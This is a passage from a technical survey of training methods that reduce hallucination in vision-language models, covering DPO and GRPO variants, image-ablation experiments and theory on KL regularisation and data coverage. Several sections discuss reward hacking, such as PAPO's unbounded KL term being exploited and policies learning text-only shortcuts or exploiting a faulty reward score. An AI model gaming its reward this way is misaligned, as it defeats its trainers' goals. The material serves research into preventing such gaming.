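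DEEPO's second change is to enlarge the updates for tokens the model is very confident about in wrong answers and reduce them in correct ones. Updates to such tokens normally have little effect, because the softmax gradient is small when one token has nearly all the probability. In wrong answers, hallucinated passages received about 1.8 times the average weight, but the enlarged updates also affect harmless words such as articles.

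| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE | HallusionBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.3 | 64.1 | 43.9 |
| GRPO | 83.7 | 68.6 | 44.7 |
| GRPO with prefixes only | 84.7 | 68.2 | 49.3 |
| Fine-tuning on expert solutions, then GRPO | 85.0 | 69.4 | 51.2 |
| Full DEEPO | 85.8 | 69.7 | 53.3 |

HallusionBench tests models with questions about misleading images, VideoMMMU tests reasoning about educational videos, and VideoHallucer tests for hallucination in video. On VideoHallucer, GRPO scored 52.0 and DEEPO scored 57.6. Each result for a trained model is an average over four runs, which makes these figures more reliable than most in this field. All of these tests use questions, so they do not measure what a model leaves out of a description.

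Much of the benefit comes from having expert solutions at all. Fine-tuning on them before GRPO, which is close to the remedy in OPA-DPO, achieved 6.5 of DEEPO's 8.6-point gain over GRPO on VideoMMMU. The difference between the two methods is clear on that test but small enough to be chance on POPE and HallusionBench. Helping with groups in which every answer is wrong may also matter less than the argument suggests. A version of DEEPO that took the prefix from a correct answer in the same group, and so could not help such groups, kept about 71% of the gain on VideoMMMU.

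DEEPO does not help when a model confidently gives the same wrong answer every time. If all eight answers call the scooter a motorcycle, the semantic entropy is zero, so no prefix appears, and the advantages are also zero. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that every method that rewards only outcomes shares it. A reward that does not depend on the rest of the group can at least discourage the error. SCAPO, for example, gives −1 to a clause that mentions an absent object, even if all eight responses mention that object. This makes "motorcycle" less likely but does not supply the word "scooter", which has to come from a correction or further fine-tuning.

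## Making the reward depend on the image

Even when a group contains correct answers for GRPO to reinforce, the model may have reached them without using the image. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward for the final answer does not indicate which parts of the image justify it.

Suppose a training set asks "Is there a fork beside the plate?" about many photographs of meals, and the answer is yes for 80% of them. A policy that always says yes earns 80% of the available reward. It also stops learning, because its eight answers about each photograph are either all right or all wrong, which makes every advantage zero.

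DPO has a similar weakness. With the image *v* and the prompt *x* written separately, suppose training changes the probability of each response by a factor $e^{g(x,y)}$ that is the same for every image. The DPO loss for a pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\,]\big),$$

which does not contain the image. If the preferred responses differ from the rejected ones in wording or length, the model can fit the preferences from the text alone.

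In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training depends on the images by removing them from 10,000 preference pairs. They trained Bunny, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on the pairs with and without images. The version trained without images scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better. Ordinary DPO had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that could have come from the images.

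### Training without images

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on seeing the training images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for 100 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and kept the vision encoder frozen. The runs differed only in what accompanied each question, and they ran each condition with three random seeds. Before training, the model answered 17.5% of the test problems correctly with the real diagrams and 9.0% with grey rectangles in their place.

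| Shown with each training question | Gain with real test images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain with grey test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 points | 100% | 1.9 points |
| Text derived from the image | 17.1 points | 72% | 2.4 points |
| Nothing | 13.7 points | 57% | 1.5 points |
| Grey rectangle | 12.5 points | 52% | 1.4 points |

Training without images produced about half of the gain. The share was still about half on the questions where the untrained 3-billion-parameter model already gave a readable answer, so learning the expected answer format does not explain it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey rectangles in place of images produced 78% of the gain (95% confidence interval 64% to 92%).

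The last column shows that all the trained models needed the images at test time. A model can therefore depend on an image to answer correctly even if its improvement did not come from images. The common check of removing the test images cannot show whether the improvement came from images.

Ye and colleagues also tested what the 3-billion-parameter models had learned. The models improved at reading a value at a marked position by 14.3 points after training with real images and by 13.8 points after training with grey ones. To test whether the models could find a named point in a plot, they used pairs of images with the same question but different correct answers, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and scores zero. Training with real images raised accuracy on this test by 1.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable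 from no useful change.

Longer training made the model worse at finding points. After 400 steps with real images, two runs reached 43.6% and 45.3% accuracy on the geometry problems, but their accuracy on the image pairs fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. These runs also trained the vision encoder, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

The geometry experiments by Zhang and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, gave similar results on other tests. They trained on Geometry3K with blank images, with images from unrelated problems, or without the question text. The scores are averages over four visual mathematics benchmarks.

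| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| GRPO with the correct images | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| GRPO with blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| GRPO with unrelated images | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| GRPO with the question text removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

Blank images produced 50% of the normal gain for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one, close to the shares Ye and colleagues found. The two studies used the same model family and training problems, so they are not fully independent. The share also depends on the data. When Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller model on two other datasets, blank images produced 72% and 83% of the gain.

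Lucky guesses help explain how a model learns from blank images. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems with blank images, and the smaller one solved 7.6%. If every problem were equally easy to guess, 40% of the larger model's groups of five answers would contain at least one correct answer, as would 33% of the smaller model's groups. GRPO then reinforces the reasoning that led to the correct answers, and some of that reasoning is sound. This fits the larger model's results on MathVerse, one of the four benchmarks. Normal GRPO raised its accuracy by 5.0 points on questions whose text gives most of the information, but by only 1.7 points on questions that depend mainly on the diagram.

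These experiments are about mathematics, where better reasoning is valuable even if the model learned it without images. In training to reduce hallucination, the same result would be a failure, because the training is meant to make the text follow the image.

### Penalising answers that ignore the video

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked when Qwen3-VL-8B came to rely on such shortcuts during GRPO training on video questions. At intervals, the model answered 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of events, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. At first, 75 to 78% of its answers stayed the same. This share rose to 91% between about steps 16 and 24, and a second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same curve.

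Xu then added a penalty of strength λ to the reward:

$$r=0.9\,a+0.1\,f-\lambda\,a\,\mathbb{1}[\text{same answer after shuffling}],$$

where *a* is 1 for a correct answer and *f* is 1 for the correct format. The penalty applies only to correct answers that do not change. Subtracting these from all correct answers gives the share that are correct and do depend on the order of the frames.

| λ | Same answer after shuffling | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed | Wrong |
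|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 78% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 | 67% | 47% | 14% | 39% |
| 2 | 48% | 38% | 17% | 45% |

Correct answers that depend on frame order rose from 4% to 17% of the total, so the penalty had some of the intended effect. But wrong answers rose by 27 points. Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and that the penalty removed the inflated part. Another possible explanation is that the reward favours some wrong answers over correct ones. At λ = 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, while a correct answer that the model still gives after the frames are shuffled earns 0. Some of the penalised answers may also have been legitimate, since a single frame can be enough to answer a question about the order of events.

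The penalty worked better when it started early. Fifty steps of training at λ = 1 lowered the share of unchanged answers to 60% when training began before the sudden rise, but left it between 78% and 88% when training began after the shortcut was established.

Because the penalty and the test both shuffle frames, a model could do well on both by recognising a shuffled video and changing its answer. Playing a clip backwards would be a better test if the question had a different correct answer in each direction and the model had to get both right.

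### Pairs that differ only in the image

mDPO adds preference pairs in which the response stays the same and the image changes. If $v_w$ is the original image and $v_l$ a version with less information, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v_w,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid v_w,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v_l,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid v_l,x)}\right).$$

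If training changes the response's probability by the same factor for both images, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at ln 2. A preference for certain wording therefore cannot reduce the loss. A second added term, the anchor, helps keep the preferred response at least as likely as it was under the reference policy. OPA-DPO, covered in the previous section, combines DPO with similar terms and uses partly masked images.

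| | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER hallucination rate | Object recall on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 58% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| With DPO | 56% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| With mDPO | 42% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| With DPO | 65% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| With mDPO | 54% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

The improvement on LLaVA is more convincing because object recall stayed slightly above its starting level. Bunny lost eight points of recall, so part of its improvement comes from naming fewer objects. Removing the image pairs from mDPO raised Bunny's CHAIRs on Object HalBench from 27.0% to 40.3%, and removing the anchor raised it to 34.3%.

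The best sign that mDPO makes the model use the image comes from questions with false premises, which the model has to check against the picture to reject. On these, Bunny scored 0.83 out of 6 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. However, MMHal-Bench has only 12 such questions, and on questions about attributes the score fell from 3.92 to 3.08.

The benefit of image pairs depends heavily on the choice of the worse image. Wang and colleagues got their best result with a random crop of less than 20% of the original. When they used an unrelated photograph instead, Bunny's CHAIRs was 40.7%, no better than without image pairs. They suggest that such a photograph is too easy to recognise as wrong.

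Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, raise the same objection to damaged images in general, because a model can learn to recognise the damage instead of the content. Their method, JoMPO, uses pairs of intact images that look alike but differ in one respect, such as a butterfly facing left in one and right in the other. Each image has its own correct response, and DPO runs in both directions, so the response preferred for one image is rejected for the other. If the model's preference between the two responses shifts by Δ whichever image it sees, these two losses add up to

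$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

which is lowest at Δ = 0. A preference based on text alone therefore only makes the loss worse. JoMPO also trains the model to find each response most likely with its own image, less likely with no image and least likely with the other image.

Kim and Yoon trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same 5,000 pairs with three methods. CHAIRs on Object HalBench was 28.3% with DPO, 26.0% when they added cropped images and 12.3% with JoMPO. Object recall on AMBER was 59.0%, 57.6% and 58.9% respectively, so the lower rate with JoMPO did not come from naming fewer objects. The advantage was less consistent for the 13-billion-parameter model, whose hallucination rate on AMBER was 24.1% with JoMPO and 23.4% with cropped images.

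Similar images would also make a good test of whether mDPO's training on crops teaches a model to use visual content. A model that has learned to do so should give different answers to the same question about the two butterflies, whereas one that has learned only to recognise crops will do no better on that pair than before.

### PAPO: a KL term that training maximises

*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar idea to GRPO. The method, PAPO, hides random patches of the image and rewards the policy for responding differently to the masked version:

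$$J_{\text{PAPO}}=J_{\text{clip}}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid v,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid v,x)\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid v,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid v_{\text{mask}},x)\big).$$

Here $J_{\text{clip}}$ is GRPO's usual clipped term. The KL penalty, weighted by β, measures how much two models' outputs differ on the same image, and training keeps it small. The new KL term, weighted by γ, has the opposite sign, so training increases the difference between one model's outputs on two versions of the image.

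Maximising a KL divergence is risky because it has no upper limit. Suppose the next word is either "dog" or "cat", and the model gives "dog" a probability of 90% with the full image and 50% with the masked one. The divergence is 0.37 nats. If the model becomes confidently wrong about the masked image and gives "dog" a probability of only 1%, the divergence rises to 3.8 nats, although its answer to the full image has not improved.

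This problem, a form of reward hacking, occurred in PAPO. It was more likely when the image was blacked out completely, probably because a black image is easy to recognise. PAPO keeps γ small, at 0.02 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.01 for the 7-billion-parameter one. For training without the ordinary KL penalty, PAPO recommends a γ of around 0.01 and reports that an additional loss on the entropy of the two output distributions is indispensable. The KL penalty against the reference policy therefore helps to stabilise the γ-weighted term, even though that term does not use the reference policy.

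Random masks worked better than masks based on the image's content. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a captioning study, also tries masks placed over detected objects.

PAPO's training directly increases the difference between the model's outputs for full and masked images, so a large difference is not evidence that PAPO has worked. Stronger evidence would come from repeating the experiment by Ye and colleagues, training models with GRPO and with PAPO on real images and on grey ones. If PAPO makes the model learn from the images, training on real images instead of grey ones should improve accuracy more with PAPO than with GRPO.

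### VES-RFT: rewarding lower uncertainty

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VES-RFT*, reward the model when seeing the image makes it less uncertain. If *Z* is the decision the model has to make, such as yes or no, the signal is the reduction in entropy,

$$\mathrm{VES}(v,x)=H\big[p_\theta(Z\mid x)\big]-H\big[p_\theta(Z\mid v,x)\big].$$

Suppose a model is asked whether a photograph contains a fork, and it says yes with a probability of 80% without the image and 95% with it. The entropy of its answer falls from 0.50 to 0.20 nats, so the signal is 0.30. The signal would be the same if the photograph contained no fork, because entropy measures confidence, not correctness. The full reward therefore adds a shaped version of this signal to a correctness score, and GRPO trains on the sum with a KL weight between 0.01 and 0.05.

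The signal fails to detect the case that matters most for hallucination, where the image reverses the model's answer. Suppose the model says yes with 95% probability without the image, and no with 95% probability after seeing an empty table. Both distributions have the same entropy, so the signal is zero, while PAPO's KL term would be 2.65 nats.

GRPO may also cancel the signal for yes/no questions. According to *Supplementary Materials for "VES-RFT"*, the model's first answer token determines both entropies, so every response in a group has the same entropy reduction. Subtracting the group's mean removes it. Even if only correct answers received it, dividing by the standard deviation would leave the advantages unchanged. The entropy reduction can affect training on these questions only if the shaping distinguishes between responses in some other way.

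For captions, the signal depends on the text and can differ between responses. However, the correctness score is 1 − CHAIRi − CHAIRs, with negative values set to zero. CHAIRs is 1 for any single caption that contains something invented, so every such caption scores zero. A caption that names no objects scores 1.

VES-RFT raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE from 82.0% to 87.0%. On test images that the researchers had blurred and partly covered, it raised accuracy from 70.3% to 75.8%. They interpret this as robustness, but if the model had become better at using visual detail, the gain should probably have been smaller on images with much of that detail removed. A general change in how readily the model answers yes could produce similar gains on both sets. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B do not help decide between these explanations, because its reported accuracy of 84.8% and F1 of 70.9 before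 training are incompatible. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no questions, that accuracy implies an F1 of at least 82.

A better test would use the same question for two photographs of a table, one with a fork and one without, and give credit only if the model answers correctly for both. POPE scores each question separately, so a model can get credit for reporting the fork in the first photograph even if it wrongly reports one in the second.

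### Testing whether the caption contains the answer

Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) found in *Ground What You See* that ordinary GRPO can increase hallucination while improving reasoning. In their method, the vision-language model plans where to look, captions the relevant regions, reasons and then answers. A separate text-only model receives the caption and the question, and the vision-language model earns a caption reward if the text-only model answers correctly. A caption that omits or misstates the relevant detail will usually earn no reward.

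The reward has two loopholes. The text-only model may guess the answer from the question, so that any caption earns the reward. The policy may also infer an answer from common language patterns and write it into the caption as if it came from the image. Testing the text-only model on the question alone would expose the first problem, and the reward could then count only the improvement from adding the caption.

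The other two parts of the method do not involve the image directly. The first selects training questions by sampling 64 responses to each and keeping the half of the questions with the highest variance in reward. If the model answers correctly with probability *p* and the reward is 0 or 1, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5. The selection therefore removes questions that the model always or never gets right. But a model that guesses on a yes/no question is also right about half the time, so the selection can favour questions on which the model isn't using the image.

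The second part, conflict regularisation, addresses updates on one example that change the model's answers to another. Training on a photograph of a plate with a fork, for instance, may make the model more likely to report a fork beside every plate. Pan and colleagues represent each example *i* by $f_i$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the last layer, and compare examples by the cosine similarity of these gradients. For a batch of *B* examples, the added loss is

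$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conflict}}=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\sum_{j\in P(i)}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_i,f_j)\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_i,f_k)\big)},$$

where *P*(*i*) contains the examples whose similarity to *i* is below a threshold. The loss pulls these closer and pushes the overly similar ones apart, so that updates carry over between examples to a moderate degree. A threshold of 0.54 worked best.

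| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VideoHallucer | POPE | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.5 | 84.4 | 63.7 |
| GRPO | 42.3 | 83.6 | 69.3 |
| Full method | 50.8 | 88.7 | 69.4 |
| Without the caption reward | 48.6 | 86.6 | |
| Without conflict regularisation | 48.3 | 86.8 | |
| Without sample selection | 49.4 | 87.5 | |

GRPO improved the mathematics score (MathVista) but lowered both hallucination scores, and the full method reversed this. The caption reward and conflict regularisation contributed about equally, so we cannot attribute the whole improvement to better use of the image. Pan and colleagues report no test with images removed or swapped. It would be useful to edit a detail in the image and check whether the caption and the final answer both change. If only the caption changes, the model is describing the image correctly but not using the description to answer.

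### Questions that cannot be answered without looking

The remedies so far change the loss or the reward. Ye and colleagues instead changed the questions, keeping ordinary GRPO with a reward for correctness and format. A program generated plots of labelled points and questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Each plot also had an altered version with the same question. The alteration usually changed the answer, but in some pairs it did not, so the model also had to learn which changes to ignore.

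As a check that the questions required the image, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered each one 16 times with the image and 16 times without it. It succeeded without the image only 0.3% of the time. For 93% of the questions, the image raised the success rate and the model gave a mix of right and wrong answers, a mix GRPO needs to learn.

On new plots with more points than any in training, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and 87.5% after 100. Accuracy was zero when the test images were grey. A model trained on grey images for 30 steps showed almost none of this improvement when tested on real plots. Across four random seeds, models trained on real images were on average 35 percentage points more accurate than those trained on grey ones. These controls show that the model needs the image to answer and that it learned the skill from images.

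Including images was not enough to make the reward depend on them. In another run, the prompt contained the real plot and a text description from which the model could work out the answer. The training reward came close to its maximum, but when the model was later given the image alone, its accuracy had risen by 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for training without the description. SARGO avoids this particular problem because the policy sees the extra information only after it has written its response.

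The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout training, so the model improved by making better use of the same visual information. This is encouraging for reducing hallucination, since a model that overlooks an empty motorcycle seat may already encode that the seat is empty. But Ye and colleagues tested the model only on coordinate plots, not on descriptions of photographs.

Training only on plots also lowered accuracy on a broad set of ordinary visual questions, from 50.9% to 41.9% after 30 steps. When plots made up a third of the training data, accuracy on those questions was 51.9%, and the model kept more than 80% of the improvement in finding points. Training only on ordinary questions raised accuracy on them to 54.8% but did not make the model better at finding points.

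## Theoretical guarantees and the data coverage they need

The experiments so far report what training did to particular models on particular data. Theorems about KL-regularised learning are more general: they state how much data is enough, provided that certain assumptions hold. Most have the form

$$J(\pi_{\text{comp}})-J(\hat\pi)\le B(n)\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the policy learned from *n* labelled responses, $\pi_{\text{comp}}$ is a comparison policy, and *B*(*n*) shrinks as *n* grows. The small probability δ allows for unlucky data. The theorems usually treat a whole response as a single choice with a single reward, a setting called a contextual bandit.

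In some theorems *J* is the expected reward, and in others it is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. The second kind of guarantee doesn't ensure that the model rarely hallucinates. In the earlier example, where the reference policy hallucinates in 35% of responses, the exact optimum at β = 1 still hallucinates in 16.5%.

### Three kinds of coverage

Suppose a model has to name the vehicle in a photograph of a scooter. The reference policy answers "a scooter" 25% of the time, "a motorcycle" 74% and "a boat" 1%, and people label responses sampled from it. Data coverage depends on the ratio

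$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is how many times more often a policy gives a response than the reference policy does. A high ratio means that the policy relies on a response about which the data contain little information.

Global coverage takes the largest ratio that any policy could have. Single-policy coverage includes only the comparison policy, which here always answers "a scooter". Coverage within a KL ball includes every policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below some limit.

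| Coverage | Largest ratio | Response with that ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 100 | "a boat" |
| KL ball of 4 nats | 93 | "a boat" |
| KL ball of 1.39 nats | 45 | "a boat" |
| KL ball of 0.5 nats | 22 | "a boat" |
| Single policy (always "a scooter") | 4 | "a scooter" |

A policy that always answers correctly has a KL divergence of −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats, from the reference policy. Even the tightest KL limit that allows this policy also allows one that says "a boat" 45% of the time, so limiting KL divergence is a weak safeguard against rare responses.

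If the reference policy never produced "a boat", the global constant would be infinite, but the constant for any KL ball would be at most 4, because a policy that ever produced "a boat" would have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. If the reference policy produced "a boat" once in a million responses, the constant for the 4-nat ball would be about 336,000. Real models match the second case because their probabilities are never exactly zero.

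### Why DPO needs global coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use these definitions to separate DPO from methods such as PPO that sample from the policy during training. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is bounded.

Suppose the reference policy outputs "a scooter" 25% of the time, "a motorcycle" 75% and "a boat" never, so every preference pair compares the first two. With a reward of 1 for the right answer, "a scooter", and β = 0.5, the optimal policy outputs "a scooter" 71% of the time and "a motorcycle" 29%. A policy that outputs "a scooter" 0.71% of the time, "a motorcycle" 0.29% and "a boat" 99% has the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities.

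Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even under a more generous assumption. They assume that the reward a policy implies through the DPO formula is close to the true reward, on average, over the reference policy's responses. If the implied reward is too low by 0.01 for both "a scooter" and "a motorcycle", their probabilities fall by 2%, and the difference goes to "a boat", which has zero probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is then infinite, so the regularised objective is minus infinity.

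The damage to the answers themselves is much smaller, with the share of correct ones falling only from 71.1% to 69.7%. But at β = 0.01, the same error would move 63% of the probability to "a boat". The theorem also shows only that such a policy fits the data, so training may not find it.

With global coverage, DPO's shortfall is at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{glo}}$ is the global coverage constant and $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implied reward.

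For PPO-style training, the constant for a KL ball replaces $C_{\text{glo}}$. The proof assumes that the reward model's scores lie between −*R* and *R* and that training finds the best policy for them. That policy must score at least as well as the reference policy, which pays no penalty. Its advantage in reward is at most 2*R*, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

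This argument works because PPO estimates the penalty from the policy's own responses, so an answer of "a boat" would increase the penalty. The method needs new responses from the policy, but they don't have to be labelled.

For a real model, the theoretical advantage may be small. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.5, the limit is 4 nats, and the constant in the table falls only from 100 to 93. At β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, and every policy in the example satisfies it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence still allows exponentially large ratios.

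Their practical remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from unlabelled responses that the policy generates during training. On a text-only summarisation task, the KL divergence of a 2.8-billion-parameter model was 69.0 nats after DPO and 49.0 after HyPO. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries 44.4% of the time after DPO and 50.5% after HyPO. These are averages over three runs.

### Two claims about DPO and the KL divergence

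These results seem to contradict Yang and colleagues' argument that the KL term stops DPO from learning responses the reference policy almost never gives. If DPO does not keep the KL divergence small, it is unclear how the KL term could have that effect.

Yang and colleagues study unlikely responses that appear in the preference pairs. They reason from the full objective, in which the penalty covers everything the policy writes, and so assume that DPO behaves like an exact solution to that objective. Song and colleagues study responses that appear in none of the pairs, and assume only that DPO is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses.

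Both problems can occur in the same model. In the earlier one-word example, the reference policy gives the preferred word, "scooter", a probability of one in a million and the rejected word, "motorcycle", 99%. Training could fit this pair by making "motorcycle" almost impossible while all other words keep their relative probabilities. The other words would together rise from 1% to 99.99%, but "scooter" would reach only 0.01%. The KL divergence would be 4.6 nats, yet the model would almost never give the correct word. In the earlier calculation, "scooter" reached 86% because the gradient acted directly on that word's softmax input. In a network with shared weights, either result is possible.

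The published measurements are consistent with this explanation. Yang and colleagues measured the KL divergence on GPT-4V's revised responses and found an average of 0.039 nats per token after DPO. Song and colleagues measured it on summaries that the trained models wrote themselves and found 69.0 nats. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so this is at least 1.3 nats per token. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

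Making responses outside the data more likely can also be useful. In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses start with equal probability, and the second shares half its features with the first and half with the third. If people prefer the second response to the first, training shifts weight towards the third response's features. A shift of one unit changes the three probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred response becomes less likely, but the model still improves if the third response is the best. OPA-DPO and mDPO add loss terms that discourage such a drop, so they could sometimes prevent useful generalisation.

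### A penalty that grows faster than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL regularisation is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is equivalent to penalising the policy's average ratio,

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

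This quantity limits how much the reward model's errors can matter. If *e*(*y*) is the error for response *y*, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e(y)|\big]\le\sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(y)^2\big]}.$$

The second factor is the reward model's error on the kind of data it was trained on. A policy with a small average ratio therefore cannot have a true reward far below its estimated reward.

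Suppose that "a boat" appears once in 100 labelled responses to the scooter photograph, and that a noisy label gives it a score of 1.5 although its true reward is 0. The estimates for "a scooter" (1) and "a motorcycle" (0) are correct. The optimal policies for these estimates are as follows.

| Penalty | "a scooter" | "a motorcycle" | "a boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 14% | 0% | 86% |
| KL, β = 0.3 | 76% | 8% | 16% |
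| KL, β = 0.5 | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| Average ratio, β = 0.1 | 94% | 0% | 6% |

When the KL penalty's weight β is small, the policy exploits the faulty score, and when β is large, the policy keeps the original mistake. No value of β makes the model answer correctly more than about 76% of the time. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which DPO shows the same pattern.

Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio, χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm, and it clips the resulting difference between the two responses. When β suits the comparison policy, the guarantee is

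$$J(\pi_{\text{comp}})-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi_{\text{comp}}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where the symbol ≲ hides a constant factor. *J* is the expected reward without a penalty, the true reward lies between 0 and *R*, *V* limits the differences between implied rewards, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Only the comparison policy's coverage appears, so the guarantee is useful even if the reference policy covers other policies badly.

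The theorem assumes that the candidate policies include the optimal policy under a combined chi-squared and KL penalty. It also assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, so it does not cover human-corrected responses such as those in RLHF-V. The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model and grows from about 7 at *R* = 1 to about 22,000 at *R* = 5.

The stronger penalty also makes rare correct responses harder to learn. In the earlier one-in-a-million example with β = 0.1, the KL optimum multiplied the probability of the faithful response by about 22,000, whereas the optimum under the combined penalty multiplies it by only about nine. The guarantee still holds because it compares the result with well-covered policies, and a policy that reliably gives a one-in-a-million response is not well covered.

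Some researchers instead propose adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO, as Yu and colleagues do in their first training round. Huang and colleagues prove that this does not generally provide a single-policy guarantee, because the proofs of such a guarantee rely on a convexity condition that language models do not meet.

### Faster learning when the penalty is part of the goal

Most guarantees require a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to reach a shortfall of ε in expected reward. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that about 1/(βε) samples can be enough if the objective *J* includes the KL penalty.

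A policy's shortfall equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, by the identity in the section on the training objective. Near the optimum, this divergence grows with the square of the reward error, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to a quarter. The reward error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the number of samples required falls from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. At β = 0.01, both formulas give 10,000, so the advantage disappears. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better on the hardest problems.

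Zhao, Ye and colleagues also show how a second round of labelling can reduce the cost of poor coverage. Their method first labels responses from the reference policy and trains an intermediate policy, then labels responses from that policy and fits the reward to both sets. The required number of labels is proportional to

$$\frac{D^2}{\beta^2}+\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},$$

where *D*² measures how much more two candidate reward functions can disagree on one response than they do on average over the data. In the scooter example, *D*² can be as large as 100. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the two terms add up to 20,000. If coverage multiplied the second term instead, the total would be a million. This supports training in rounds with new labels, but the result needs good coverage at the start. When the proof assumes coverage within a KL ball instead, coverage remains a multiplier.

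Single-policy coverage can still be enough when new labels are unavailable. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) obtains the 1/ε rate by using pessimistic reward estimates, which are lowered by a larger margin for responses with less data.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, give a simple version for problems with *S* prompts and *A* possible responses to each. For a response that appears *N* times in the data, the margin is

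$$\sqrt{\frac{4\log(2SA/\delta)}{N}}.$$

In the example with 100 labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.9 for "a scooter", which appears 25 times, and 4.4 for "a boat", which appears once. The estimated reward for "a boat" falls from 1.5 to −2.9. With these lower estimates and the same KL penalty of β = 0.1, the policy outputs "a scooter" more than 99% of the time, instead of 14%.

If *C* is the largest ratio for the optimal policy, the shortfall in this setting is, up to logarithmic factors,

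$$\frac{SAC}{\beta n}\;\text{ for large }\beta,\qquad\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\;\text{ for small }\beta.$$

Ji and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both cases. The change between the cases occurs around $\beta=\sqrt{SAC/n}$, which is 0.1 with one prompt, three responses, *C* = 4 and 1,200 labels. Among the earlier bounds they list for methods without pessimism, the best one that does not assume such coverage contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

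In this form, the margin is impractical for captions. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, and almost none will appear in any dataset. A usable version would have to estimate a reward model's uncertainty about captions outside its training data, which is much harder than counting.

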